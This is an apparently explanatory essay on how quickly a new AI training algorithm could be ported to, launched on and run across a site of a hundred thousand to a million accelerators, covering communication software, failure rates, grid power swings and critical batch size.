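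- For expert parallelism, the router decides during the calculation how much data goes to each expert, while NCCL needs to know the amounts in advance. When the model is in use, developers often have to send enough padding for the worst case. Meta wrote an operation that reads the true amounts from the GPU. In the most favourable inference test, it cut the time for a decoding step from 164 to 27 milliseconds.

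Of these examples, mixtures of experts best illustrate how a new algorithm can affect existing software. They are still transformers, but they broke an assumption that had held for earlier models, so the software needed a new kind of operation.

All this reduced the time for a training step by up to 12%, so a run that takes 90 days with NCCLX could take up to 102 days without it. If the new algorithm communicates in similar ways, a developer in a hurry could start with the standard library and improve it during the run. The standard library has other drawbacks at this size, such as a slow start. It also used about 10 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU in early Llama 4 experiments, though Meta cut that almost in half.

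### Whether the chips suit the algorithm at all

In the 2024 essay *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern questioned whether good software can make the algorithm fast on the installed chips, as assumed so far. GPU data centres suit training that splits into large batches, with many chips working on each step. A breakthrough might instead need millions or billions of small steps, each depending on the one before. Gwern's candidates include a better method for updating weights that doesn't divide well among machines, a return to recurrent designs, and training in which finding the single most useful example matters more than processing many random ones.

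In that case, a few dozen or perhaps a hundred GPUs could do all the work in each step. Adding more would slow the job down, because the extra time spent exchanging data would exceed the time saved on arithmetic. The rest of the site could run older models but couldn't help with the new one. The best machine would be a single very fast processor. Gwern's example is the Cerebras chip, which takes up most of a silicon wafer. According to the company's marketing figures, it completes one iteration of a scientific calculation in 28 microseconds, compared with about 2,000 microseconds on a cluster of ordinary processors.

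Gwern gives the example of a chip that takes 1 millisecond per training step where a GPU takes 50. Half a year of training on the faster chip is about 16 billion steps, which would take 25 years on GPUs, so an owner of GPUs would have no hardware overhang. Gwern puts the probability of this outcome at under 25% and adds that other kinds of breakthrough would suit existing data centres well. For example, if training came to rely on searching through many possible solutions, the chips could explore them almost independently.

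New chips would take years. Hooker cites a typical cost of $30–80 million and two to three years to develop a next-generation chip, and factories would then have to produce it in quantity. Buying chips of an existing design would be quicker, but a maker of unusual chips can't suddenly supply enough for everyone. A serial method would need far fewer machines than a GPU site has chips, though, so the first buyer might start soon. Many copies of the finished model could then run on the idle GPUs, if using the model is less serial than training it.

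A good reply to Gwern is that researchers mostly find algorithms that suit the hardware they have. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery. Most of the ideas behind deep neural networks existed decades before the networks became successful, but the processors of the time were bad at the parallel arithmetic the networks need. GPUs, built for graphics, changed that in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the idea to current models and warns that chips designed for transformers may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds. If a promising idea runs badly on GPUs, researchers can do fewer experiments with it and will often give up. An algorithm that produces a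 convincing result can therefore probably already run on GPUs.

This argument seems right for designs like capsule networks, which are slow even on one GPU, but it is much weaker against Gwern's serial case. A method made of small steps can run well on one GPU, so a researcher with a small experiment would have no reason to drop it. The difficulty appears only when someone tries to spread the job over thousands of chips. Tests at increasing scale would expose it early, but by then the discovery would already have been made, and rivals may be looking for other hardware.

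*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers anticipate new chips and develop algorithms for them before the chips are widely available. A breakthrough from such work could have few suitable machines to run on. But the chips in a large data centre will probably suit the new algorithm at least moderately well, if only because researchers will have discovered it on similar chips.

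### How much of the work AI systems can do

Porting is largely programming, and AI systems have become much better at it. The early measurements used the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a set of tasks in which a model has to write a faster kernel to replace existing PyTorch code. KernelBench checks each new kernel by running it on random inputs and comparing its outputs with those of the original code.

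In February 2025, METR published results from a modified version of the KernelBench benchmark. It removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on recent models, then gave most AI systems 300 attempts at each task on a single H100. OpenAI's o3-mini made the code 1.81 times as fast on average, and taking the fastest result from any system on each task raised the average to 2.01 times. The optimisation would pay for itself after 27 hours of computing. But the systems failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel for the transformer's central operation, to new constraints. METR concluded that they could not yet replace human kernel engineers.

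That was a year and a half ago, and those models are now far behind the best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, on a task of speeding up training code, the company's models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. METR found that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR can measure. AI systems have also ported large programs. In 2026, a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days.

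The factor of 52 is a poor guide to how much well-tuned software can improve. Code that already reaches 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times as fast, unless the new version also does less arithmetic. But the first code for a new algorithm will usually be slow, and going from 4% to 40% requires only a tenfold speedup. AI systems now seem good at this kind of improvement. For a transformer variant, kernels that once took specialists weeks may take days. A design with new patterns of communication would probably still take weeks, and longer if engineers had to work out how to divide it among chips. These estimates are guesses, since nobody has published a timed port of an unfamiliar architecture to a very large site.

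Bun's engineers could also check the new program against the old one throughout the work. With a new algorithm, engineers can check small tests against the researchers' slow version, but nobody has a correct full-scale run to compare with.

Kernel tests leave out much of what matters for large-scale training. METR's tasks covered only inference on a single GPU, so they required neither gradients nor communication between GPUs. A kernel passed if its outputs were within 0.01 of the correct ones. A kernel with outputs of about 1 that were each 0.1% too large would easily pass, but if that error multiplied through 100 layers, the final result would be about 10% too large. METR also discarded one implausibly fast result. The kernel had apparently received memory that still held the correct answer from the original program.

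Some errors are too rare to show up in a small test. After the main training of Apertus, Coles and colleagues used a program for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The program's processes chose communication ports at random, and two on the same machine sometimes chose the same one. The chance of such a clash was about 0.6% at small scale but about 78% on 256 machines, roughly what a 0.6% chance on each machine would produce. An AI system that tested its code on one machine would almost certainly have judged it correct. Feedback was also slow, because building a single software package for these runs could take 8 to 10 hours.

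Engineers can find some of these faults without occupying the accelerators. Si and colleagues wrote stand-ins for the GPU and network software so that the real communication library could run on ordinary processors. They imitated a job on about 98,000 GPUs by running 32 processes on each of 3,072 servers, and found that connections silently failed above roughly 64,000 processes. An AI system could use such a set-up to test and repair communication code at nearly full scale while the site was busy with other work. Rounding errors on the real chips and a slow loss of accuracy over weeks of training would only show up in the large test runs or the final run.

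## Starting one job on a hundred thousand accelerators or more and keeping it running

Once the software is ready, operators have to take the chips off their current work, connect them into one job and keep it running. Starting a job on about 100,000 accelerators takes minutes. Keeping it running is harder, because a larger job has more parts that can fail.

### Freeing the machines

A large site rarely has a single user. Colossus 2 serves three companies. Operators seldom publish how much of a site's capacity is used to train models and how much to answer customers' requests. In June 2024 Meta described clusters that ran thousands of training jobs a day for hundreds of internal teams. Some used one GPU for a couple of minutes, while others needed thousands of servers. Operators could pause some jobs, but many were urgent or had to run around the clock.

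The developer's own training jobs are the easiest to interrupt. A job that regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state, can stop after the next one and resume from it weeks later. Chips that answer customers' requests could probably switch just as fast, but the developer would lose revenue, and it can't simply take back chips it has rented to another company. How much of a site is available therefore depends mostly on contracts and on how strongly the developer believes in the new algorithm.

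Meta can easily restart the software inside a job, but drivers and firmware often take hours to install or require a reboot. The company normally updates them on a small share of its machines at a time so that the rest stay in use. If a new algorithm's code needed a newer driver on every machine, operators would have to interrupt the whole site or wait for the gradual update to finish.

Bringing new machines into service takes far longer. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200s. Planning for such a site starts 6 to 12 months before the chips are generally available. The planners have to estimate power use from the maker's limited data, decide how many chips to buy and start installing the network and cooling. After installation, they measure real jobs and correct the power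 settings. At an installed site, this work is already done. Meta's site can also switch between training and inference, because the planners sized its power supply for pretraining, the long main run on large amounts of text, which needs the most power.

A developer may not want to use the whole site for one job. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that laboratories have moved away from such runs. He supported a very large training run at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data storage company. From data on a couple of dozen production runs, he concludes that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days on medium-sized clusters. Short runs are easier on the staff and let developers spot a bad model before it has used weeks of computing. He thinks companies are still finishing giant sites mostly because they committed the money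 years ago.

Lockwood admits that his talk is partly opinion, and a couple of dozen runs may not represent the leading laboratories. His explanation also rests on the disappointment with GPT-4.5, so it depends on current algorithms. An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale would restore the incentive to run larger jobs. But if he is right about current practice, the first job to fill a whole site may run into faults that smaller jobs never triggered.

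### From free machines to the first training step

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, used up to about 98,000 GPUs at Meta to time the steps of restarting a job after a failure. In one type of restart, the system stops the whole job, releases every GPU and requests them all again, which is close to a first launch.

| Step | Time at about 98,000 GPUs | Effect of scale |
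|---|---|---|
| Allocating the machines | Up to 5 minutes, much less with spare GPUs on standby | Not the main problem |
| Setting up connections | About 200 seconds | Up from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs |
| Starting PyTorch, loading a checkpoint, checking machines | Part of a restart of up to 10 minutes | Little growth |
| First training step | About 200 seconds, against 20 for a normal step | Varies a lot between runs |

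Allocation, connections and the first step take about 12 minutes in total. The first step is slow because the job has to load its first data and compile some of its code. All these figures come from very few runs because tests of this size are expensive.

The time needed to set up connections grows fastest. Before GPUs can exchange data, every process in the job has to find the processes it will communicate with. In Nvidia's standard library, the processes contact a single coordinator one after another, and Si and colleagues found that the last of 100,000 waited 100 seconds. The time needed to map the network grew with the square of the number of GPUs.

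Salpekar and colleagues' start-up time of about 200 seconds is a better guide to a real launch than the 22 seconds or so that Si and colleagues' results suggest. Si and colleagues report that the standard library needed over four minutes at 96,000 GPUs and that Meta's replacement, NCCLX, was up to 11 times as fast. The two results probably differ because the elevenfold gain covers only the creation of one group containing every GPU. A job has about ten groups for its different forms of parallelism, and NCCLX makes some connections only when the job first needs them. Salpekar and colleagues, who also used customised software, timed the start of all connections.

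A power law through the two measured points gives an extrapolation to a million accelerators:

t(N) = 200 seconds × (N / 98,000)^1.36

For N = 1,000,000 the result is about 4,700 seconds, or roughly 80 minutes. Two data points are too few to establish how the time grows, and engineers might remove the bottlenecks that cause the steep growth. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of GPUs, it would be 34 minutes.

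Rehearsals on ordinary processors, like the one Si and colleagues used for their communication code, can also speed up part of a launch. When Salpekar and colleagues imitated 100,000 GPUs this way, the groups of machines took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that time.

A developer that controls its own chips could probably get from the decision to the first normal training step in a few days. Most of that time would go on updating software, removing bad machines and repeating failed attempts. This estimate is a guess, but if the job had to start only once, even a slow launch would add little to a delay of weeks.

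### Failures at a hundred thousand accelerators

Most large training is synchronous, so every GPU has to finish a step before any can begin the next. If one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues report that this worked well on about 32,000 GPUs. There were 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers (about 8,000 GPUs), which means the whole job was interrupted about every two and a half hours. It still made progress for 95–97% of the elapsed time, a measure called effective training time.

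Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Faults in the GPUs' fast memory were the most common, at 23%, followed by faults in devices attached to the server's internal data bus, at 18%. A firmware bug stopped storage drives from saving anything. Software errors caused only 7% of interruptions, but this was a mature job, and the first run of a new algorithm would surely have more.

Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures on 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes and the restart time at up to 10 minutes. If each restart takes the full 10 minutes, the job trains for only 8 minutes in every 18, an effective training time of 44%. A run that would take 90 days without interruption would then take about 203.

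The calculation assumes evenly spaced failures. If failures come at random and each one forces a new restart, the job makes progress only when the previous ten minutes were free of failures, which is e^(−10/18), or 57%, of the time. Both figures leave out the work lost since the last checkpoint, which could be large. Meta's usual checkpoint interval of 100 steps is about 33 minutes, so a synchronous job that failed every 18 minutes would have to save its state much more often.

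The failure rate is also uncertain. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, the rate at 32,000 implies one every 50 minutes at 100,000, much less often than every 18 minutes. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs, based on the record of Meta's earlier Llama 3 model, which had about 4 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers.

One likely reason for the gap is that the 32,000-GPU job was recurring, and engineers had already removed many unreliable machines. A job spread over several buildings also depends on more network equipment. In a hardware overhang, the machines would have been in use for some time, which makes the lower rate more likely, but new software would raise it again.

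### Letting part of the job fail

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most full restarts by dividing the GPUs into replicas, which can fail separately. Their test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs in four buildings. Each held a full copy of the model, as in ordinary data parallelism. When a GPU fails, the system does the following:

1. The healthy replicas wait up to 60 seconds for an answer, then drop the failed replica and repeat the step.
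2. They carry on training with 11 replicas while the system replaces the GPU and restarts the failed one.
3. The restarted replica copies the current weights from a healthy replica while the others compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so all 12 finish with the same weights.
4. It then trains normally again.

Repairing the replica still takes 10 minutes, but the whole job stalls for only 3. In an 18-minute cycle, the job therefore runs at full capacity for 8 minutes and at 11/12 of capacity for 7. Effective training time rises to 80%, and the 90-day run would take about 112 days.

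The 80% is slightly optimistic because it uses a total stall of three minutes per failure. In the full-scale test, the job stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. The three-minute total seems to assume fixes for two faults that together added a minute and a half, but the team had not yet repeated the test with those fixes. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72%.

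Dropping a replica also leaves some steps with less data. To find out whether this harms the model, the team trained models with 3 billion active weights on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at a time. The loss fluctuated for a while, but the finished models were about as good as those from undisturbed runs. Lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. This is encouraging for transformers, but a new algorithm might train poorly when some of its data is missing. A developer could repeat the test during validation, since it needs only a few hundred GPUs.

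If the algorithm can't do without the missing part, other machines have to compute it. Lee and colleagues give each group of GPUs an ordered list of several data portions, of which it normally computes only the first. After a failure, the surviving groups reorder their lists so that one of them computes the missing portion. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40–50% less time than with full duplication of the work. It still required two to three times the computation of a job without failures, so 600,000 GPUs would do the useful work of 200,000 to 300,000. Meta's method requires much less computation where the algorithm tolerates it.

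### Failures at a million accelerators

The figures below for a million accelerators are extrapolations that assume failures are random and independent, and that the GPUs sit in 125,000 servers of eight. The last two columns give the share of time the job would spend making progress, first if each failure still caused a 10-minute restart, then if it caused only a 3-minute stall.

| Source of the failure rate | Interval at 100,000 | Interval at 1,000,000 | Progress with 10-minute restarts | Progress with 3-minute stalls |
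|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 50 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 14% | 55% |
| Llama 3 | 29 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 3% | 35% |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 0.4% | 19% |

A full restart would also take longer than 10 minutes. Lee and colleagues project that it would take more than an hour at 600,000 GPUs, with a failure every five minutes. If connecting a million GPUs takes 80 minutes and failures come every five minutes on average, the chance of completing the set-up without a failure is about one in nine million, so a synchronous job of this size could not start with current software.

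Operators would have to start the job in groups of GPUs that connect separately and then join. With 8,192 GPUs per replica, the job would have about 122 replicas, and the loss from repairs would be small because only two to six would be under repair at any time. The main obstacle is stalls that stop all the replicas at once. To make progress 90% of the time, the job could stall for only about 30 seconds per failure at the lowest failure rate and 11 seconds at the highest. Meta's system waits up to 60 seconds just to detect that a GPU has failed.

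Faster detection looks possible. Another Meta tool traces a stuck job to a faulty machine in under five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. But the whole cycle of detecting a fault, dropping the replica and readmitting it would have to get many times faster. A developer in a hurry would more likely train on 100,000 or 200,000 accelerators and use the rest of the site for tests, other models or inference. The training run would then have to be longer or smaller.

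### Slow machines and silent errors

A machine can also hold up a job without failing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that overheated GPUs, busy processors and congested links can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Ardestani and colleagues found that power limits can cause the same problem. If each rack reduced its own speed when it ran short of power, the slowed racks would delay the whole job, so Meta lowers the limit for every accelerator on the affected part of the supply at once.

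Silent data corruption is worse because the faulty chip keeps running at normal speed but returns wrong numbers. In Salpekar's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from such corruption or other numerical errors, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

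Meta also built a test that runs the same small training job repeatedly on one server and compares the saved results. Engineers have to switch off some fast routines that can give slightly different answers each time, so that any difference points to a faulty machine. Operators could run the test on idle machines before a launch, although it may miss a chip that makes errors only rarely.

The failure counts imply that Meta's job ran for roughly 74 days. At the same rate, a million-GPU site would have about three newly faulty servers a day, each taking hours or days to diagnose. This is also an extrapolation, and better automatic tests could reduce the diagnostic work. A new algorithm would add to that work. Engineers who know how a transformer normally behaves can recognise a strange jump in its weights. With an unfamiliar method, they would first have to find out whether the jump came from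 a broken chip, a bug or the algorithm itself.

If operators notice corruption late, they may have to return to a checkpoint from before the error and repeat days of training. Keeping older checkpoints and testing the model often limits how much they have to repeat.

### Power swings

Synchronous training makes the power use of all the chips rise and fall together. They run at nearly full power while computing and are almost idle while exchanging gradients. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds, so a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW one moment and 7 MW the next. Ordinary data centres have a much steadier load because they run millions of unrelated tasks.

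*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the power swing for 100,000 H100s at 66.7 MW. If the swing grows in proportion to the number of chips, it would be 667 MW for a million H100s, and newer chips each use more power. Checkpoints, failures and restarts cause further drops in power at irregular times.

Power stations can't follow such changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10–20 MW a minute, so a single turbine would need at least half an hour to follow a swing of 667 MW. The momentum of spinning generators absorbs small mismatches between supply and demand, but larger mismatches disturb the grid's voltage and frequency and can damage equipment.

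Smaller swings in power can also do harm if they are regular. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and small swings that repeat at one of those frequencies can build into large oscillations. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured training jobs whose swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Regions joined by long power lines can oscillate against each other less than once a second, and neighbouring generators once or twice a second. The shafts of large turbines vibrate faster, at 7 times a second or more, and prolonged resonance can crack them.

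In January 2019, a faulty power-plant unit in Florida drove oscillations of about 200 MW that spread across a large part of the grid until operators shut the unit down. Jensen and colleagues write that the event damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption. In the calculation for 100,000 H100s, the power swing has an amplitude of 24.9 MW at its main frequency. A million H100s would produce about 249 MW, more than the faulty unit did.

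A large site can also endanger the grid by disconnecting from it. When a distant fault makes the voltage dip several times, a data centre may switch to its backup generators to protect its equipment, and the grid suddenly loses a large load. This happened in Virginia in July 2024, when 1.5 GW of data centres disconnected at once. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes studies in which ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, put the safe limit for a sudden loss at 2.6 GW for the whole state and 2.0 GW for West Texas. A million accelerators of the Colossus 2 type would draw 2.6–3.0 GW with cooling, so one site could reach the statewide limit by itself.

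The quickest remedy is to give the chips useless work whenever they would otherwise be idle. Engineers at Meta added a setting for this called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". Choukse and colleagues built a more careful version, Firefly, which monitors each GPU and fills the gaps with matrix multiplications. It slowed the real job by less than 5% but occupied many processor cores. At gigawatt scale, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a small expense for a company trying to save a month.

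Newer chips have some built-in protection against power swings. Nvidia lets operators of its GB200s limit how fast power rises or falls, set a minimum power draw and delay the drop when a job stops. These functions also waste energy and can interfere with recovery. In Salpekar's test, 98,000 GPUs suddenly went idle after a failure, which triggered the power smoother and added 45 seconds to the stall.

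Batteries can smooth the load without wasting so much energy. The first Colossus site in Memphis uses Tesla's large battery packs. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that rescheduling jobs takes minutes to hours, far too slow for swings of a second or less, while batteries can respond in time. Jensen and colleagues propose putting them in or near the racks, where they also protect the site's own wiring. Their 10 kW prototype turned millisecond drops in power into changes spread over 30 seconds or more, but it was built for part of one rack and is far smaller than a gigawatt site would need.

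*Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation* (2026) warns that smoothing the total load doesn't always reduce the grid's oscillations, because the grid reacts much more strongly near its natural frequencies. The controls have to target those frequencies, which change with the state of the grid.

A site that already runs large training jobs will have some of this equipment, but a new algorithm can change how often the site's power use rises and falls. If each training step took four seconds, for example, the power would swing 0.25 times a second, the same frequency as the Florida oscillation. Engineers could measure the swings in a test on a few thousand GPUs, then change the step length or raise the minimum power before using the whole site.

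Converting a site that has mostly served customers could take longer. Each utility sets its own limits on how fast a site's power draw may change and how strongly it may swing at critical frequencies, and it can fine the operator or cut the site's supply for breaking them. If the site has no suitable batteries, ordering and installing them could take months. Until then, the developer would have to keep the chips busy with useless work or run a smaller job.

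## How long the training run itself must last

The shortest possible duration of a run depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how fast the site can do it:

time = training FLOP / (number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × effective training time)

Take a million accelerators with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 35% utilisation with no stalls. Together they do 8.75 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. The peak speed fits the chips at Colossus 2, since Epoch AI's totals for the site come to about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per accelerator in 8-bit format, or half that in 16-bit format. A developer who could train entirely in 8-bit format at the same utilisation would halve every time in this table:

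| Training compute | 100,000 accelerators | One gigawatt (465,000) | 1,000,000 (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 2.6 days | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 66 days | 14 days | 6.6 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.6 years | 284 days | 132 days |

The gigawatt here is IT power alone. If it also has to cover cooling, the times are 20–40% longer.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with what has leaked about the run. According to an analysis of leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed those chips would have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, so Epoch AI's estimate implies a utilisation of 31%. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's. A run of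 10²⁸ FLOP would be 20 times as large, which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate of about 5× a year.

If the new algorithm had a compute-equivalent gain of ten, a million accelerators could match Grok 4 in 16 hours. But these times are lower bounds. With the stalls estimated earlier for a million accelerators, the job would make progress only 19–55% of the time, so the 6.6-day run would take 12 to 35 days. The formula also assumes that a million chips finish a job ten times as fast as 100,000, which is true only if the work divides evenly among them.

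### Steps that have to follow one another

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so it cannot begin until that step finishes. The length of a run is therefore the number of steps times the duration of each step.

A run of 100,000 steps takes 23 days at the 20 seconds per step that Salpekar and colleagues measured. Extra accelerators shorten the run only if they share the work on each batch, which makes the steps shorter, or process larger batches, which can reduce the number of steps. Two-second steps would cut the run to 2.3 days, and halving the number of 20-second steps would cut it to 12 days.

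Twenty-second steps probably mean the batches were very large. If the GPUs were H100s at 35% utilisation, they did about 7 × 10²⁰ operations per step. The largest model Salpekar and colleagues consider has 900 billion active weights and needs 5.4 × 10¹² operations per token, so a batch would have held about 130 million tokens. A smaller model would imply an even larger batch. This is a guess about their set-up, but it suggests that more chips could shorten the steps considerably. Whether larger batches would also help depends on the algorithm.

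### How large a batch can usefully be

The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the data, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a whole country. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. As the batch grows past what is called the critical batch size, the estimate becomes accurate, and doubling the batch again doubles the arithmetic per step but gives almost the same change to the weights.

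McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a simple relation between the number of steps S and the amount of data D needed to reach a given loss:

(S / S_min − 1) × (D / D_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and D_min is the amount of data with a very small one. They define the critical batch size as D_min / S_min. Since the batch size B is D / S, the relation can be rewritten as

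D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit) and S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

| Batch size relative to the critical size | Steps relative to the minimum | Data and arithmetic relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

A developer in a hurry might use the critical batch size, accepting twice the minimum arithmetic to cut the number of steps to twice the minimum. Going further saves too little time to justify the extra hardware. A batch ten times the critical size needs ten times as many accelerators to keep each step the same length, and the run still takes more than half as long as it would at the critical size.

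McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a way to predict the critical batch size that needs little compute, based on how much gradients vary between examples. On tasks from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, the prediction was accurate to within about a factor of ten. The predicted size rose during training, because once a model predicts well, it takes more examples to identify its remaining errors.

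The quick estimate of critical batch size has not worked well for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that it assumes a simpler update method than Adam and a loss that curves equally in every direction. They instead measured the critical size directly, by training copies of a saved checkpoint with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each and finding the largest batch that did not raise the loss. In models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The quick estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

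This pattern suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them as training goes on. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, it needed 43% fewer steps than in the original run and reached a slightly better loss. A similar reduction would cut a run from 100,000 steps to 57,000, and from 23 days to 13. Developers of leading models may already use this method, though, since *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that some large runs change the batch size during training.

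The critical size for a whole run seems to depend mostly on how much data the run uses. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on the size of the model. They got almost the same exponent as *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), whose formula they quote as

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

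The agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different models, data and training methods. The formula defines the critical size as the point where training needs 20% more data than the minimum. This is more cautious than the definition McCandlish and colleagues use, and by their relation it equals a fifth of their critical size.

An ordinary dense transformer uses all its weights for every token. If one were trained with Grok 4's compute, the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight would give it 2 trillion weights and 41 trillion tokens. The formula then gives a critical batch size of 57 million tokens, at which the run would take about 860,000 steps. Batches five times as large would cut this to about 285,000 steps but require twice the minimum data. No batch size would bring the run below about 140,000 steps, so 100,000 is the right order of magnitude but somewhat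 optimistic for a run of this size. All these numbers are extrapolations, because the formula comes from a model with 302 million weights.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the number of steps its own place in the scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / M^β + C / K^γ

N is the number of weights, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. A larger batch reduces only the third term, so it can't make up for having too few steps. The law, fitted to 246 training runs, implies that the batch size with the lowest loss for D tokens of data is 0.667 × D^0.566. For 41 trillion tokens, that is a batch of 34 million tokens and a run of 1.2 million steps. A developer in a hurry would use larger batches and accept the extra cost. The fit puts the floor E implausibly close to zero, as Schaipp acknowledges, so it may be unreliable far outside the measured range.

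### What a new algorithm could change

The critical batch size depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Muon, a newer method than Adam for updating weights, tolerates large batches better. In one comparison in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), both methods needed the least data with batches of 3.5 million tokens, but beyond that size Muon's need for extra data grew much more slowly. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that in training on 10.4 billion tokens, batches of 2 million tokens raised the loss by less than 0.004 compared with much smaller ones, although the square-root formula would put the critical size at about 1.2 million.

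An algorithm could also be worse in this respect. In Gwern's serial case, each of many small steps depends on the one before, so the critical batch size is very small.

Developers can measure the best batch sizes during validation. One of Schaipp's two sets of training runs comes from a study that used nearly a million GPU-hours to do this, which is about an hour's work for a site with a million accelerators. Schaipp got nearly the same result from 28% of the runs.

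Changing the model's size can also shorten the run. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that a model smaller than the rule of thumb recommends, trained on more data, can reach the same loss sooner, because its steps are shorter and the extra data raises the critical batch size. In their large-batch experiments, a model with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight took less time and compute than one with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight. This assumes that a smaller model takes proportionally less time per step. If a site had so many chips that every step took the same time whatever the model's size, a larger model trained on less data would finish first, though it would waste a lot of arithmetic. Real sites fall between these two cases.

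### How short a step can be

Splitting a batch among more accelerators gives each one smaller matrices to multiply, which need more memory traffic per operation. Below about 900 rows, an H100 working in 8-bit format is limited by memory bandwidth. Traffic between chips also becomes a bottleneck, often before memory does.

Fixed delays eventually limit how short a run can be. An A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, however small, and messages between chips also take microseconds. Today's runs are far from this limit. When 4,096 GPUs trained the language model Falcon-180B, one multiplication on one chip took roughly a millisecond.

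Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run can get before these effects matter. Their model reduces a transformer to its big matrix multiplications and searches for the fastest way to divide them among the chips. The main assumptions are:

- The run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per weight.
- Each batch holds about 4 million tokens, and the model has about 100 layers. Both numbers would grow in larger models, but their effects roughly cancel.
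- The chips are H100s in groups of eight with fast links inside each group and a slower network between groups.
- Each multiplication, with its communication, takes at least 9 microseconds.
- No chip ever fails.

Under these assumptions, utilisation falls noticeably once a dense model needs more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding chips still speeds up training beyond that point, but each one contributes less. The absolute limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains this "latency wall" by calculating the minimum time for a training step. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step through 120 layers takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. A larger model needs more data and therefore more steps, and at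 some size the run takes more than three months even with steps this short.

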